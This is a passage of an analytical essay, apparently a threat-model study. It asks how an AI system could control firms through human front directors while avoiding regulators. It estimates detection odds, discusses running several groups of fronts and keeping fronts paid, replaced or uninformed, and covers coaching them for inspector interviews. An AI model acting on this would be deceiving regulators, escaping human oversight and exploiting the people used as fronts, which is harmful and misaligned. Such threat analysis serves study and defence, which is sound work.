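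A shared weakness can add to the individual risks. If each front has a 2% risk and they all depend on an intermediary with a separate 10% chance of exposure each year, the chance of surviving three years falls from 74% to about 54%. A single investigation of an intermediary like Jones Brown can expose every front it supplied.

The AI can improve its odds by trying with several groups. If each group of five has a 21% chance of lasting three years and the groups are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about even with three groups and 90% with ten. But groups run by the same AI are unlikely to be fully independent. Estonian officials noticed that several firms had submitted business plans with the same mistakes, and applications by one AI might share patterns of wording that a computer could find quickly. An authority that caught one group could then search its files for the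 others.

The chance of exposure also depends on how many fronts are needed and for how long. Sonibare applied to fill all five posts at his firm himself, so five posts don't always require five fronts. If the risk of exposure is 10% a year, a robocaller who needs one officer for three months would escape it about 97% of the time. For the same risk per person, fronts are therefore much more likely to go undetected in a registration that requires one signature than at a bank with a full board.

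### Witnesses and replacements

Any front could become a witness, as the Oklahoma residents who gave evidence in Stacy's case did. A front who discovers that her boss is a computer program may feel little loyalty to it and fear it less than she would a criminal who knows where she lives.

An AI also faces the problem that its front legally holds the post or the shares. BCCI could take its shares back with the blank transfer deeds its nominees had signed, but an AI can't be a party to such a deed. One of Bayern's companies could sign for it, but a court would probably not enforce an agreement meant to deceive a regulator. The AI would have to rely on practical control, such as holding the passwords and paying the front each month. The front could still surrender the licence, as Windler did, or go to the bank with her passport and empty the account.

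An AI can, however, pay its fronts well, replace them or keep them ignorant. Payment gives them a reason to stay quiet, but it leaves bank records like those that connected the Sumco companies. Replacing a nervous director usually requires another notification or application, and the former director still remembers what she learned. After three years of regular replacements, the AI might have filled five posts with ten people, all of them potential witnesses.

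A front can't confess to something she doesn't know, but her ignorance can also endanger the firm. The people who knew least did worst in Estonian interviews, and the front who couldn't count the zeros put the firm at risk without saying anything against it. An AI could brief a front thoroughly before each interview, but the more she understands about the business, the more likely she is to notice that she isn't running it.

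An AI may manage this conflict better than a human controller would. It could answer a front's questions at any hour, keep five cover stories consistent and prepare each person for the questions they are likely to face. This help would be most useful for telephone calls and written answers, and least useful when an inspector arrives unannounced and asks a director to open the accounts and explain the last payment.
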